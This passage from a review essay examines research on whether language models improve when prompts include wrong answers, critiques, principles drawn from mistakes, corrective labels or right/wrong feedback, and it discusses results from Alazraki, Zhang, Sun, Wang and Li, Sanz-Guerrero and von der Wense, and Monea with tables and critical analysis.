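The positive-only prompt with fourteen demonstrations controls for length, which Chia and colleagues did not do. It also contains six more problems than the contrastive prompt, which makes it a harder baseline to beat. Alazraki and colleagues found that the contrastive prompt still did better in over 80% of cases.

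For solving new problems, though, the six extra correct examples accounted for a good part of the contrastive prompt's lead, which fell from an average of 1.6 points to 0.9. On GSM8K, the lead fell from 3.6 points to 0.4, and on ASDIV the prompt with fourteen correct examples was half a point ahead. For easy arithmetic problems, adding more correct examples apparently gives almost the same benefit without the need to collect mistakes.

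In editing, however, six more correct examples made almost no difference, and the contrastive prompt kept a lead of 4.2 points. Alazraki and colleagues average editing and solving together when they summarise this control, which hides the contrast. The evidence that models learn something from mistakes that they don't learn from correct answers is fairly good for editing but weak for solving.

Their other control was a prompt with two correct solutions to each question. This is a closer comparison in one respect, because both prompts contain the same questions and differ only in whether the extra solution is right or wrong. Averaged over three datasets, the prompt with a wrong solution scored 6.3 points higher in editing and 2.5 points higher in solving. It also scored higher in labelling on average, but on GSM8K the prompt with two correct solutions did slightly better, even though one might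 expect labelled mistakes to help with exactly this task.

The test covered only one model, the original Command R+, which had gained more than most from wrong answers on GSM8K. Alazraki and colleagues ran the test early, before they settled on the final instructions, and they attribute some minor discrepancies in the scores to the different wording. But with contrastive demonstrations, Command R+ solved 28.2% of the PRM800K problems in this test and 21.1% in the main experiment, a substantial difference. If a slight change in the instructions can move a score by seven points, differences of one or two points between prompts may also depend on the wording.

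### Can a model work out the explanation itself?

A critique may be unnecessary if a model can infer what is wrong by comparing the two answers. To investigate this, Alazraki and colleagues collected 300 explanations that models wrote when labelling GSM8K answers, 100 from each kind of prompt. Four people with expertise in machine learning rated each explanation as poor (0), fair (1) or good (2) without knowing which prompt had produced it. They had to ignore length and judge only whether the explanation correctly identified the answer's strengths or weaknesses.

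Explanations scored an average of 0.68 with positive-only prompts, 0.98 with contrastive prompts without critiques, and 1.01 with prompts that included critiques. The models' own critiques were thus hardly better after seeing eight worked critiques than after seeing only eight pairs of wrong and right answers. The worked critiques led to slightly more good explanations, but also slightly more poor ones.

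Alazraki and colleagues take this as evidence that models can infer high-quality critiques without being shown any. But an average of about 1 is only "fair" on their scale, and the GSM8K problems are among the easier ones in the study. Positive-only prompts also don't prepare a model for wrong answers, which may explain both their lower score here and their poor labelling scores. A model that tends to call every answer correct will explain the wrong ones badly, even if it is good at arithmetic.

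The ratings cover explanations that the models had to write. A model solving a new problem doesn't have to explain the mistakes in its demonstrations, and the ratings can't show whether it does so anyway. They do make it less surprising that critiques add so little on these problems, because a model that can explain a mistake fairly well needs someone else's explanation less.

### Do critiques constrain the model too much?

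In this study, critiques lowered accuracy. In the published abstract, Alazraki and colleagues attribute this to the critiques themselves, which they say "over-constrain the model". On this view, the model imitates the example critiques too closely and adapts less well to the new problem.

Alazraki and colleagues measured how many two-word sequences the models' explanations had in common with the example critiques. The average similarity was 0.152 when the prompt contained the critiques and 0.093 when it contained only the wrong and right answers. The explanations were also longer with critiques in the prompt, averaging 373 characters compared with 237 without. The example critiques averaged 423.

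This shows that the models copied the style of the critiques, but not that copying made their answers worse. All eight critiques in the GSM8K prompt begin with the words "The error occurs", and a model can copy that opening and still reason just as well. The human ratings also count against the over-constraint hypothesis. If imitation had interfered with the models' analysis, their explanations should have been worse, but the raters found them about as accurate as the ones from prompts without critiques. Yet the labels that followed were less accurate, by an average of 5.6 points on GSM8K. The hypothesis would still have to explain why models that analyse answers equally well label them less reliably.

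Another problem is that the researchers measured copying in the labelling task, where the model has to write an explanation, but they would need it to explain results from the solving task, where the model only has to write a solution. The model may sometimes have written a critique in the solving task too, and the researchers allowed for this by giving it room for a very long response, but they don't report how often it happened. A more direct test would be to check whether the responses that copy the critiques most closely are also wrong most often. Another would be to vary the wording of the critiques so that there was no fixed pattern to copy.

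The quality of the critiques offers a simpler explanation. GPT-4 wrote them after seeing a few examples from An and colleagues (2023), who had used such critiques to train models. Alazraki and colleagues say they inspected the correct solutions that GPT-4 wrote for some of their datasets, but they don't mention checking its critiques. At least two of the eight critiques in the GSM8K prompt contain slips.

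One of them concerns a box of 50 donuts. Bill eats 2, a secretary takes 4, and his coworkers steal half of what remains. The wrong solution has the coworkers stealing 25, half of the original 50, instead of half of the remaining 44. The critique explains this correctly but places the error in the second line, where the secretary takes her 4 donuts, instead of the third.

The other slip is more serious. Boris divides 92 pieces of candy equally among 4 bowls and then takes 3 pieces from each, and the question is how many are left in one bowl. The correct solution divides 92 by 4 to get 23 and subtracts 3 to get 20. The wrong solution subtracts 3 from 92 and stops at 89. According to the critique, the subtraction should come after the division, which is right, but the amount subtracted should be 12, because Boris takes 3 pieces from each of 4 bowls. Subtracting 12 is right only before the division,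 since 92 − 12 = 80 and 80 ÷ 4 = 20. Someone who followed both pieces of advice would calculate 23 − 12 = 11.

A model that sees this critique has to reconcile it with the correct solution that follows. The study may therefore have measured how much imperfect critiques hurt performance. That matters to anyone who generates critiques automatically, but it leaves open whether accurate critiques would help.

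Length could matter as well. The prompts with critiques were the longest in the study, and the control with fourteen correct demonstrations matched only the contrastive prompts without critiques. A critique also separates the wrong answer from the right one, which might make the two harder to compare. *The Curse of CoT* gives some reason to consider this possibility. In its experiments with 16 models and nine datasets, models that had to infer a pattern from demonstrations did worse when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. The paper suggests this is partly because the written reasoning adds distance within the context, which disrupts the model's learning from the demonstrations. Those experiments tested a model's own reasoning on pattern-finding tasks, so they don't show that critiques have the same effect. Placing the critique after the right answer would keep the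 two answers together and could test the idea.

Finally, critiques may be least necessary in mathematics. Both the wrong and the correct solution to a word problem are written out in steps, and a model that can do arithmetic can check each one. The reason for an error isn't always this visible. Suppose a company's reply to a customer wrongly promises a refund after 30 days, when the company's policy allows refunds only within 14. A corrected reply would differ in its decision and probably in its tone and length, but neither reply would include the rule. A critique could include it in one sentence. Alazraki and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only mathematics and leave other subjects to future work.

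### Revising an answer and solving a new problem

A critique is more obviously useful when a model is revising an answer than when it is solving a new problem. A critique of the faulty solution to the cookie problem can direct the model to the one step that needs changing, but it helps with a problem about jigsaw pieces only if the model was about to make a similar mistake.

The averages give this distinction weak support at best. Prompts with critiques scored 2.1 points higher than positive-only prompts in editing and 0.3 points lower in solving. But removing the critiques improved editing by another 2.2 points, so the benefit probably came from the wrong answers in the demonstrations. The gap was smallest in labelling single steps, where prompts without critiques led by only half a point on average. This task is the most like finding the fault in a solution, but the average hides large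 differences in both directions.

None of these tests resembles Self-Refine or Constitutional AI, because the critiques that Alazraki and colleagues removed were all about other problems. Even in the editing task, the model received no critique of the answer it had to correct, and the instruction didn't ask it to write one. Their results are therefore compatible with Madaan and colleagues' finding that specific feedback on the current answer led to better revisions. A user could reasonably leave critiques out of the demonstrations and still ask for a critique of the answer that needs revising.

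The editing task also gave the model the information that the answer was wrong, which it often lacks in practice. On mathematics problems, Self-Refine improved accuracy by at most 0.2 points, because the model seldom detected its errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good. The method helped more when an outside source indicated that the answer was incorrect. Much of a critique's contribution to a revision may therefore come from indicating that the answer needs fixing, which a label can do just as well.

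The rest of its value, identifying the error and how to correct it, depends on how well the critic understands the problem. Alazraki and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models tend to judge their own output too favourably, and a study of program repair by Olausson and colleagues (2024) in which critiques from a second, larger model led to greater improvements. The critic's mistakes also matter more in revision. The faulty advice about Boris's candy appears next to a correct solution that contradicts it, and the model is working on a different problem. If the model were revising an answer to the candy problem, it would have no correct solution to compare with the advice, and following the advice would change 89 to 11.

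## Does it help to turn mistakes into general principles?

A critique of one solution to the candy problem helps little with the next word problem, but a principle is supposed to apply to new problems.

### The LEAP algorithm

Zhang and colleagues' method, LEAP (Learning Principles), needs only the correct demonstrations used in an ordinary prompt. The same model carries out every step.

1. The model answers each demonstration question 15 times without seeing any examples, and software keeps only the wrong solutions.
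2. For each wrong solution, the model sees the question, its own reasoning and the correct reasoning. It explains what went wrong and states an insight that should improve future answers.
3. The model condenses these insights into a short list. The paper describes about five points, although the prompt allows eight and the published lists contain eight.
4. The user places the list above the original demonstrations, with an instruction to note the principles carefully.

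Zhang and colleagues test both the condensed list and the longer one from step 2. The preparation takes about 34 calls to the model, and the same list is then used for every question in the task. The final prompt leaves out the wrong solutions, so any loss of accuracy with LEAP can't come from the model copying them.

In one example, the model had to find the logarithm of 9 to base 1/3, which is the power to which one must raise 1/3 to get 9. It answered 2, but the right answer is −2. From this mistake, it generated the principle that one must calculate the powers of the base accurately, and it added the definition of a logarithm.

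In the new question, the model must find the logarithm of 125√5 to base √5. With ordinary demonstrations, the model correctly rewrote 125√5 as 5^(7/2) but then answered 7/2, which is the logarithm to base 5. With the principle in the prompt, it worked out that (5^(1/2))^7 = 5^(7/2) and answered 7.

The model lost a minus sign in the first problem and used the wrong base in the second. The principle mentions neither error, but it includes a textbook definition that the second problem happens to require. A teacher could have written the principle without seeing any mistakes, so the example shows that a reminder can help, but not that the model needed the mistake to produce it.

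### Gains and losses

Zhang and colleagues found their largest effects on two question sets, HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, which the model had to recall from memory. DROP questions are about a passage and often involve arithmetic. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Model | Demonstrations only | With uncondensed principles | With condensed principles |
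|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 29.10 | 32.60 | 30.35 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4 | 36.35 | 39.30 | 39.65 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4-Turbo | 38.10 | 37.85 | 38.75 |
| HotpotQA | Gemini Pro | 28.25 | 23.70 | 25.50 |
| DROP | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 63.20 | 63.35 | 63.00 |
| DROP | GPT-4 | 72.05 | 79.55 | 78.60 |
| DROP | GPT-4-Turbo | 83.40 | 83.60 | 80.00 |
| DROP | Gemini Pro | 64.60 | 67.15 | 67.60 |

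GPT-4 did better with both lists on both datasets, by up to 7.5 points. The results for the other models were less consistent. GPT-4-Turbo lost 3.4 points on DROP with condensed principles, and Gemini Pro did worse on HotpotQA with either list. The effects in mathematics were small. GPT-4's score on GSM8K rose from 93.6% to 94.2%, about eight more problems out of 1,319. For the four commercial models in the main mathematics tests (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini Pro), scores on GSM8K and a set of competition problems changed by at most 1.6 points.

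Zhang and colleagues also tested three models on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks. They report that at least one of the two lists beat ordinary demonstrations in 37 of 42 combinations of task and model. But those combinations cover only 14 tasks, which they selected for having the most meaningful differences. On the 13 tasks in their appendix, the better of the two lists beat ordinary demonstrations in 10 of 39 combinations, tied in 12 and did worse in 17. GPT-4 already had perfect scores on some of these tasks, so principles couldn't help it there. Other tasks left room to improve, and on one of them, about a table of penguins, all three models did worse with either list.

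Counting the better of two lists also favours LEAP, since chance alone will often lift one of two scores above the baseline. The paper's counts of changed answers are less favourable. They add up to 303 wrong answers that became right and 345 right answers that became wrong across all 27 tasks, in runs that appear to be from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### What the principles say

Some of the principles are just reminders about format. One of the four uncondensed principles that GPT-4 wrote for DROP is to pay attention to the format and finish with a single number. Its list for HotpotQA includes a similar reminder to end with "So the answer is". Such reminders can raise scores without improving the reasoning, because software that can't find the final answer in a response will mark a correct solution as wrong.

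When Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce the contrastive prompts of Chia and colleagues, simple improvements to the code that extracts the final answer changed the results on GSM8K by more than 10 points, about the size of the original gain. The contrastive prompts then did no better than ordinary chain of thought, and sometimes worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit principles are the key to learning from negative examples. Yet their own best result, a 7.5-point gain on DROP (150 questions out of 2,000), could have a similar explanation. Testing this would require checking how many of GPT-4's original answers were wrong only in their format.

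Other principles have little to do with the task. One Big-Bench Hard task gives clues about the order of seven objects, and GPT-4's condensed list for it recommends being clear, avoiding repetition, offering unique insights and keeping responses short. Accuracy still rose from 56.8% to 59.6%. For another task, which is to close a series of brackets correctly, GPT-4 wrote exactly the rule needed, that the last bracket opened must be the first one closed, but accuracy fell from 56.8% to 54.0%. Each change is only seven questions out of 250, so neither may mean much. Still, if the gains came from the lessons themselves, one would expect the second list to do better than the first.

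When asked to write principles for judging humorous changes to names, the model mistakenly included one of the prompt's instructions, a limit of eight principles.

### Specific and general lessons

A lesson can be too narrow or too broad to be useful. A model might conclude from the cookie problem that if a box holds four bags, it should multiply the calories in a bag by four. This is accurate but useless for most other problems. The model might also conclude that it should read every question carefully, which applies to every problem but gives no guidance on how to solve it. A useful lesson is somewhere between these, such as the rule to multiply one part by the number of equal parts.

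Zhang and colleagues think Gemini Pro lost points on HotpotQA because its principles, though correct and useful, were too focused on the questions they came from. They also consider the principles wordy and repetitive. Two of the four, for instance, are about finding everything that two people or things have in common. Condensing the list recovered 1.8 of the 4.55 points the model had lost, which fits their explanation.

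Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would help a user choose between the specific and condensed lists of principles, so they recommend trying both on questions with known answers. All eight of Gemini Pro's condensed principles for DROP are about rounding, so the list is narrower and more repetitive than its HotpotQA list, yet the model's accuracy on DROP rose by 3 points. GPT-4's HotpotQA principles came from some of the same questions as Gemini Pro's and cover much the same topics, but GPT-4 improved. GPT-4-Turbo did worse on DROP with the condensed list than with the specific one.

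Two newer methods try to get the benefits of both kinds of lesson. *M2Note* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about images, prompts for a general strategy without the original problem's names and numbers. The prompt also requires one or two situations where the strategy should not apply, which LEAP's principles usually don't include. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) sorts a model's failures into types and writes guidance for each. In tests with GPT-4.1-mini on competition mathematics and logic, descriptive guidance worked better than short guidance, and practical advice with right and wrong examples worked better than a plain list of errors to watch for. This suggests that lessons can be condensed too far, at least with this model.

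A good principle is also no use if the model doesn't follow it. In preliminary tests with models whose weights are public, Zhang and colleagues found that the models wrote useful principles but failed to apply them. Llama-2-chat-70B solved 52.5% of GSM8K problems with ordinary demonstrations and 47.0% with its own condensed principles. With principles from GPT-4, its accuracy was still at most 51.0%. On some other tasks the model repeated the formatting instructions or invented new examples instead of answering, and on one about dates its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 0.3%.

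Llama-2 dates from 2023, and later models follow instructions much better. But *TellOnce* (2026) reports that coding agents still often broke relevant rules in their prompts.

### Choosing lessons for each question

LEAP uses one list of principles for a whole task, so many of them will be irrelevant to any given question. Several other methods keep a larger collection of lessons and retrieve only those that seem relevant.

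In *Retrieved In-Context Principles from Previous Mistakes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, analyses a weaker model's mistakes. It gives each mistake a general cause, such as "Overlooking Details", and writes more specific advice. Software groups the mistakes by cause, and GPT-4-Turbo uses samples from each group to write a few principles that are included with every question. For each new question, the software also finds similar past questions in each group and adds the advice that came from them. The final prompt contains the principles and the advice but not the wrong answers.

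In one of their examples, Ashley's pizza delivery costs $15 and she wants to add a tip of one fifth of that. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered $3, which is the tip, but the question asked for the total. The general principles included double-checking the arithmetic, which was already correct. The retrieved advice was to make sure that every component is included, such as base fees. With both the principles and this advice in the prompt, the model answered $18.

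Sun and colleagues report small but fairly consistent gains. With ordinary chain-of-thought demonstrations, the average over seven datasets rose from 61.1% to 63.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 63.1% to 65.0% for Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo. Scores fell in only three of 70 comparisons across models, datasets and prompting methods, each time by 0.2 points or less. Drawing lessons from more mistakes didn't necessarily help. On a set of logic problems, Qwen-Turbo with demonstrations scored 48.2% with lessons from either 500 or 3,000 mistakes.

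These gains may come partly from the stronger model. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a teacher much more capable than its student, and advice from such a teacher can contain knowledge that the student lacks. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using one model throughout.

*Failures Pave the Way* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2023) also uses a single model, but the model learns continuously from a stream of questions. After a mistake, the model sees the correct answer, gives reasons for it and rewrites them as rules of the form "if …, then …". It then tries the question again with each rule and keeps only the rules that lead to the right answer. If no rule does, it looks for one that covers several similar failures. For each new question, the software retrieves three rules.

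The retest is a useful safeguard that LEAP lacks, since it removes advice that the model can't apply even to the original problem. It doesn't ensure that a rule is general, because a rule that gives away the original answer would pass. The model also removes duplicates and contradictions from the collection, and once there are more than 100 rules, the software discards those that have gone unused for longest. Without that limit, accuracy on questions about disability fell from 88.2% to 83.7%.

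Those questions come from BBQ-Lite, a test of social stereotypes. The rules raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's average accuracy on it from 75.4% to 91.6% when the prompt had no demonstrations, but only from 88.7% to 92.3% when it had four, chosen from earlier questions. The model could therefore also learn most of what the rules taught it from solved examples. One rule is that without information about a person's finances, one shouldn't assume they are rich or poor. This nearly states a convention of the test, in which the right answer is often that nobody can tell.

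Wang and Li (2023), in *Learning from Mistakes via Cooperative Study Assistant for Large Language Models*, add a second model, the study assistant, in a system called SALAM. The assistant compares the main model's answers with the correct ones, then stores each mistake with an analysis and a guideline. When a new question arrives, the assistant retrieves similar mistakes and writes a guideline for that question without knowing the answer. Wang and Li trained the assistant on feedback from GPT-4 but left the main model's weights unchanged. Unlike LEAP, SALAM normally shows the main model the retrieved mistakes as well as the guideline.

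SALAM raised the accuracy of Flan-T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, from 42.4% to 48.6% on 16 tasks from Big-Bench Hard, and from 76.6% to 85.3% on BBQ, the larger collection of stereotype questions. With GPT-4 as the main model, accuracy did not improve on BBQ and rose 2.1 points on Big-Bench Hard, but that test used so few questions that the difference probably comes from only one or two answers.

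Too many guidelines reduced accuracy. When Wang and Li retrieved ten items for BBQ regardless of how similar they were, accuracy dropped to zero because the model imitated the guidelines and wrote more of them. Adding the assistant's analysis of the error had a similar but milder effect, lowering Flan-T5's accuracy on BBQ from 85.3% to 80.0%. Wang and Li say the long analyses led the model to write its own analysis rather than an answer. Alazraki and colleagues suspected the same kind of imitation in their prompts with critiques.

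### Do the mistakes matter, or only the advice?

All these methods add advice to the prompt, and advice can help even if it doesn't come from mistakes. To find out what the mistakes contribute, one could have the same model write a list of principles of the same length from the same solved examples, without any wrong answers, and compare the two lists. Zhang and colleagues compare LEAP only with demonstrations that have no principles, so LEAP's gains could come from the mistakes, the extra instructions or both.

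Sun and colleagues compared retrieved advice with advice from randomly chosen mistakes. The retrieved advice did better with every prompting method they tried, and random advice sometimes did worse than none. This makes it unlikely that any extra text would work as well. But both kinds of advice came from mistakes, so advice based on correct solutions to similar questions might have worked equally well.

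Yang and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time, but they always drew the rules from mistakes. In another result, rules from questions about physical appearance improved accuracy on questions about social class by 10 points, while rules from the social class questions brought no improvement. The two rules that the model used most often were about the physical punishment of children and about job candidates who misrepresent their experience. Yang and colleagues see this as a sign that the rules capture general social knowledge. They may be right, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model benefits from a record of its own weaknesses on a task. The test also had only 50 questions, so the gain amounts to five more correct answers.

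Wang and Li ran the most direct comparison, using three versions of SALAM. In the first, the assistant wrote a guideline for the new question without retrieving any mistakes. In the second, it based the guideline on retrieved mistakes, but the main model did not receive the mistakes themselves. In the third, the main model received both the guideline and the mistakes. The main models included LLaMA (7 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion).

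| Model | Questions | No advice | Guideline without retrieved mistakes | Guideline from retrieved mistakes | Guideline and mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | Big-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 46.4 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| Flan-T5 | BBQ | 76.6 | 76.4 | 82.2 | 85.3 |
| LLaMA | Big-Bench Hard | 26.1 | 20.0 | 27.6 | 28.3 |
| LLaMA | BBQ | 24.7 | 24.4 | 31.1 | 32.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | Big-Bench Hard | 24.9 | 25.4 | 24.3 | 25.7 |
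| GPT-NeoX | BBQ | 26.0 | 33.5 | 33.1 | 26.5 |

Guidelines without retrieved mistakes helped Flan-T5 on Big-Bench Hard but not on BBQ. On Big-Bench Hard, they gave 4.0 of the 4.7 points that the full system added, so most of the benefit came from having advice at all. On BBQ, the improvement depended entirely on retrieval. BBQ questions follow templates, so a similar past question can help a lot in answering a new one. But retrieving correct answers to similar questions lowered Flan-T5's accuracy on BBQ to 72.0%, while retrieving mistakes without guidelines raised it to 79.8%.

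The results for the other two models are less informative because neither clearly beat random guessing on BBQ's three-option questions under any condition. Even for Flan-T5, the comparison isn't entirely controlled. The assistant had learned to write feedback from GPT-4's comments on Flan-T5's own mistakes, so some of those comments may have influenced the guidelines it wrote without retrieval.

Mistakes are most likely to help when they reveal something the model couldn't otherwise know. Yang and colleagues tested this by relabelling every tweet that contained a hashtag as offensive, a rule the model couldn't work out from reading the tweets alone. GPT-3.5-Turbo matched the new label on 16.8% of the changed tweets without help, and on 26.5% with rules drawn from its mistakes. One of those rules was that a controversial hashtag makes a text likely to be offensive, which is only partly right.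 Four demonstrations without any rules did better, at 31.9%, and combining them with the rules reached 38.9%. Accuracy rose above 80% when Yang and colleagues wrote the correct rule into the prompt themselves, which shows that the model could follow the rule but had trouble working it out from its mistakes.

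## When have labelled mistakes failed to help?

Methods that draw principles from mistakes usually leave the mistakes out of the final prompt. Other researchers have kept them in, labelled as wrong, and in several of these experiments the mistakes either did not help or made performance much worse.

### Negative examples in task instructions

People who label data for researchers usually work from written instructions, which often include examples of what not to do. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected such instructions for 61 language tasks in a dataset called Natural Instructions. Each task has a definition, a list of things to avoid, and on average about five positive and two negative examples. If the task is to write questions about how long an event lasts, a negative example might be a question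 that the text already answers. In the prompt, each negative example includes an input, a bad output and the reason it is bad, but no corrected output.

Mishra and colleagues gave these instructions to GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and BART (140 million parameters), after training BART on 49 of the tasks. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 by how much their wording overlapped with reference answers. Removing the negative examples raised GPT-3's score from 24 to 44 and BART's from 32 to 35. In three other tests of BART, on less familiar kinds of task, removing them added zero to two points. Mishra and colleagues suggest that BART had partly learned to handle negative examples during training.

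The 20-point difference for GPT-3 is large but hard to interpret. The score doesn't show whether GPT-3 imitated the bad outputs, and removing those outputs also removed the accompanying reasons and shortened the prompt. GPT-3 also tended to write redundant text, which lowers an overlap score even when the text contains the answer. Replacing the negative examples with additional positive ones would have been a better control.

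People who rated the parts of the instructions found negative examples useful for some tasks, such as writing questions. Telling the models what to avoid sometimes helped too. Adding the list of things to avoid to a one-sentence prompt raised BART's score on making a minimal change to a text from 34 to 58, but lowered its classification score from 7 to 4.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, a larger successor, and trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on different kinds of prompt. They tested each copy with every kind of prompt on 119 new tasks. The table gives some of the scores, again for overlap with reference answers. All of them are for test prompts that contain a definition of the task and two positive examples.

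| Prompts used in training | No negative examples | Two negative examples | Two negative examples, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 46.4 | 44.2 | 44.3 |
| Definition and two positive examples | 54.3 | 53.5 | 52.7 |
| The same, plus two negative examples | 53.5 | 54.3 | 50.2 |
| The same, plus explanations | 51.9 | 52.5 | 52.6 |

The researchers write that negative examples "help a little bit", but the best scores with and without them are both 54.3. Eight of the copies had seen no negative examples in training, and seven of these did worse when the prompt contained them, by 0.2 to 3.0 points. The two copies that had trained with negative examples did slightly better when the prompt included them. Training with negative examples could therefore remove the harm, but it didn't make the model better than one that had never seen any. Explanations lowered the best score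 further, which the researchers relate to the model's modest size.

### Corrections that taught the wrong lesson

The negative examples in these datasets don't show the right output for the same input. In *Corrective In-Context Learning*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) showed a model the true labels next to its own errors, expecting this to help it classify texts more accurately. Their method has three steps.

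1. The model labels a new text after seeing eight correct demonstrations.
2. The model labels each of the eight demonstration texts, using the other seven as demonstrations.
3. The corrective prompt presents the eight texts again, each with the model's predicted label and the correct one. It ends with the new text and the model's first prediction for it, and the model fills in the correct label.

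In one of their prompts, the model has to classify questions by the type of answer they call for. It had labelled a question about the name of the world's tallest mountain as "entity", and the prompt gives the correct label, "location". The new question is what the stars are made of. The model first predicted "description" and should now change this to "entity".

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-J 6B on 17 datasets, with five random seeds for each configuration. They varied how many of the eight predictions in the prompt were wrong, from none to all. They scored performance with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives rare labels the same weight as common ones.

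The corrective method matched ordinary demonstrations when the prompt contained no wrong predictions, because the model repeated its first answer. It was already significantly worse than ordinary demonstrations when two of the eight predictions were wrong (*p* = 0.004), and the gap grew as the share of corrections rose. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the corrections confused the models about the task.

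When all eight predictions in the prompt were wrong, Qwen2.5's score on film reviews, which are either positive or negative, fell from 90.2 to 9.8. The two scores add up to 100, as they would if the model had reversed every one of its first answers. Llama's score on product reviews fell from 91.1 to 8.0. The models seem to have learned from the demonstrations that the predicted label was always wrong, rather than being confused by them. They then applied this pattern to new texts, where their first prediction was usually right.

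Something similar probably happened with more than two labels. On AG News, where the model sorts news stories into four topics, Llama's score fell from 83.6 to 13.5. A model that changed every label would get every previously correct answer wrong, so it could score at most about 16, by fixing all its errors. A score of 13.5 suggests that Llama fixed most of its errors.

The corrective prompt therefore makes two changes at once. It adds wrong labels to the demonstrations, and it changes the task from labelling the text afresh to revising an earlier answer. Revising well depends on knowing how often the first answers are wrong, which the demonstrations misrepresent. All eight show errors, whereas Qwen2.5 would mislabel only about one of eight randomly chosen film reviews. In the editing task of Alazraki and colleagues, where wrong answers in the demonstrations did help, every answer needed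 correcting, so a model that learned always to change the answer would have been right.

Prompts with fewer corrections did much less harm. With two corrections out of eight, Llama lost at most 0.9 points on any dataset. With four, Qwen2.5 did better than with ordinary demonstrations on 11 of the 17 datasets, mostly by less than three points. A loss of 13.7 points on one dataset cancelled those gains. On DBpedia, which has 14 categories, four corrections raised the scores of three of the four models by 2.9 to 7.3 points, possibly because eight ordinary demonstrations can't include all 14 category names and a wrong prediction may add a missing one. The claim that corrective prompts consistently do worse is true of the averages but not of every case.

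Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that their models were small, though preliminary tests with a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave similar results. They also think corrections might work better in another prompt format or on problems with several steps, where a correction could fix an intermediate step. Their prompts contained no instructions, so only the words "Predicted label" and "Correct label" indicated what the two labels meant.

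They also found that choosing demonstrations the model had originally got wrong didn't help, even when the prompt showed only the correct labels. Liang and colleagues had more success with past errors, but they chose demonstrations that resembled the new question. An example's difficulty may matter less than its similarity to the question.

### Learning from "right" and "wrong" alone

Writing a corrective prompt requires knowing the right answer, but often the only feedback available is whether the model's answer was right. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, studied whether a model can learn from such feedback. Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards, which signal how good an action was. In a contextual bandit problem, the learner makes one choice for each input and sees only the reward for that choice. Reinforcement learning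 usually changes a model's weights, but in this study only the prompt changed.

One of their datasets, Banking77, consists of messages from bank customers, and the model chooses among 77 labels for what the customer wants. The prompt doesn't list the labels. After each answer, the software adds the message, the answer and a sentence of feedback to the context. If the model labels a message about a failed payment "declined transfer", the software tells it that the answer is correct and adds "Good job!" If it labels a question about changing a PIN "verify top up", the software tells it that the answer is wrong and adds "You can do better!" The prompt begins with an instruction to use the feedback to make better predictions.

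Monea and colleagues compared a context containing all earlier attempts with one containing only the successes. A third version used a new random sample of about a tenth of the successes for each question. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B after 5,000 to 10,000 attempts. The last column is for a prompt with as many correct demonstrations as would fit.

| Dataset (labels) | No examples | All attempts | Successes only | Random tenth of successes | Correct demonstrations |
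|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 (150) | 24.6 | 29.2 | 83.6 | 81.4 | 94.4 |
| Banking77 (77) | 17.2 | 10.4 | 64.8 | 66.0 | 84.6 |
| NLU (68) | 33.8 | 32.2 | 57.8 | 70.6 | 84.4 |
| TREC-fine (50) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 61.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| TREC (6) | 47.6 | 41.2 | 74.4 | 83.6 | 87.2 |

When the context included all the model's attempts, it learned almost nothing, and on three of the five datasets it ended up less accurate than with no examples. Leaving out the failed attempts made it far more accurate on all five. A larger model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, also did poorly when the context included every attempt, and its accuracy tended to fall over time on four of the five datasets.

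The gap between the successes-only context and the context with all attempts exaggerates the effect of any single failure, because the model's answers become its later examples. A model that does slightly worse at first collects fewer successes, which makes it do worse still. With failures included, Llama got only about one in eight answers right on Banking77, so its context was mostly wrong answers, which left less room for successes. Monea and colleagues also made the model's answers more random in the successes-only version, which helps it discover new labels. But that doesn't explain the gap, because no level of randomness they tried made the version with all attempts work well.

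With random sampling, failed attempts did less harm as examples but still didn't help. Llama's accuracy was 45.8% on Banking77 and 58.2% on CLINC150 when the software sampled from all attempts, compared with 66.0% and 81.4% when it sampled only from successes. Sampling only from failures gave 21.4% and 20.8%, close to the scores with no examples.

Monea and colleagues conclude that the rewards drive the learning, because removing or reversing them left "negligible gains". This is true of the version with the full history, but with random sampling, attempts without any feedback still raised accuracy from 17.2% to 30.8% on Banking77 and from 24.6% to 38.8% on CLINC150. The model evidently learned something just from seeing more messages and plausible labels. It did worse when the context contained only its failures, even though each was marked as wrong.

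### How much information is in "wrong"?

Part of the difficulty is that labelling an answer "wrong" may rule out very little. Suppose a bank sorts messages into just two groups, "card" and "transfer", and the model puts a question about a PIN under "transfer". If that is labelled wrong, the answer must be "card", so the negative label is as good as a correction. With 77 groups, 76 possibilities remain, and the model would have to make 76 different wrong guesses about the same message to identify the right label by elimination.

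The difference can be measured in bits, where one bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If all *N* labels are equally likely, learning that a guess is right gives log₂ *N* bits, and learning that it is wrong gives log₂(*N*/(*N* − 1)) bits.

| Possible labels | Information in "right" (bits) | Information in "wrong" (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 0.26 |
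| 77 | 6.27 | 0.019 |
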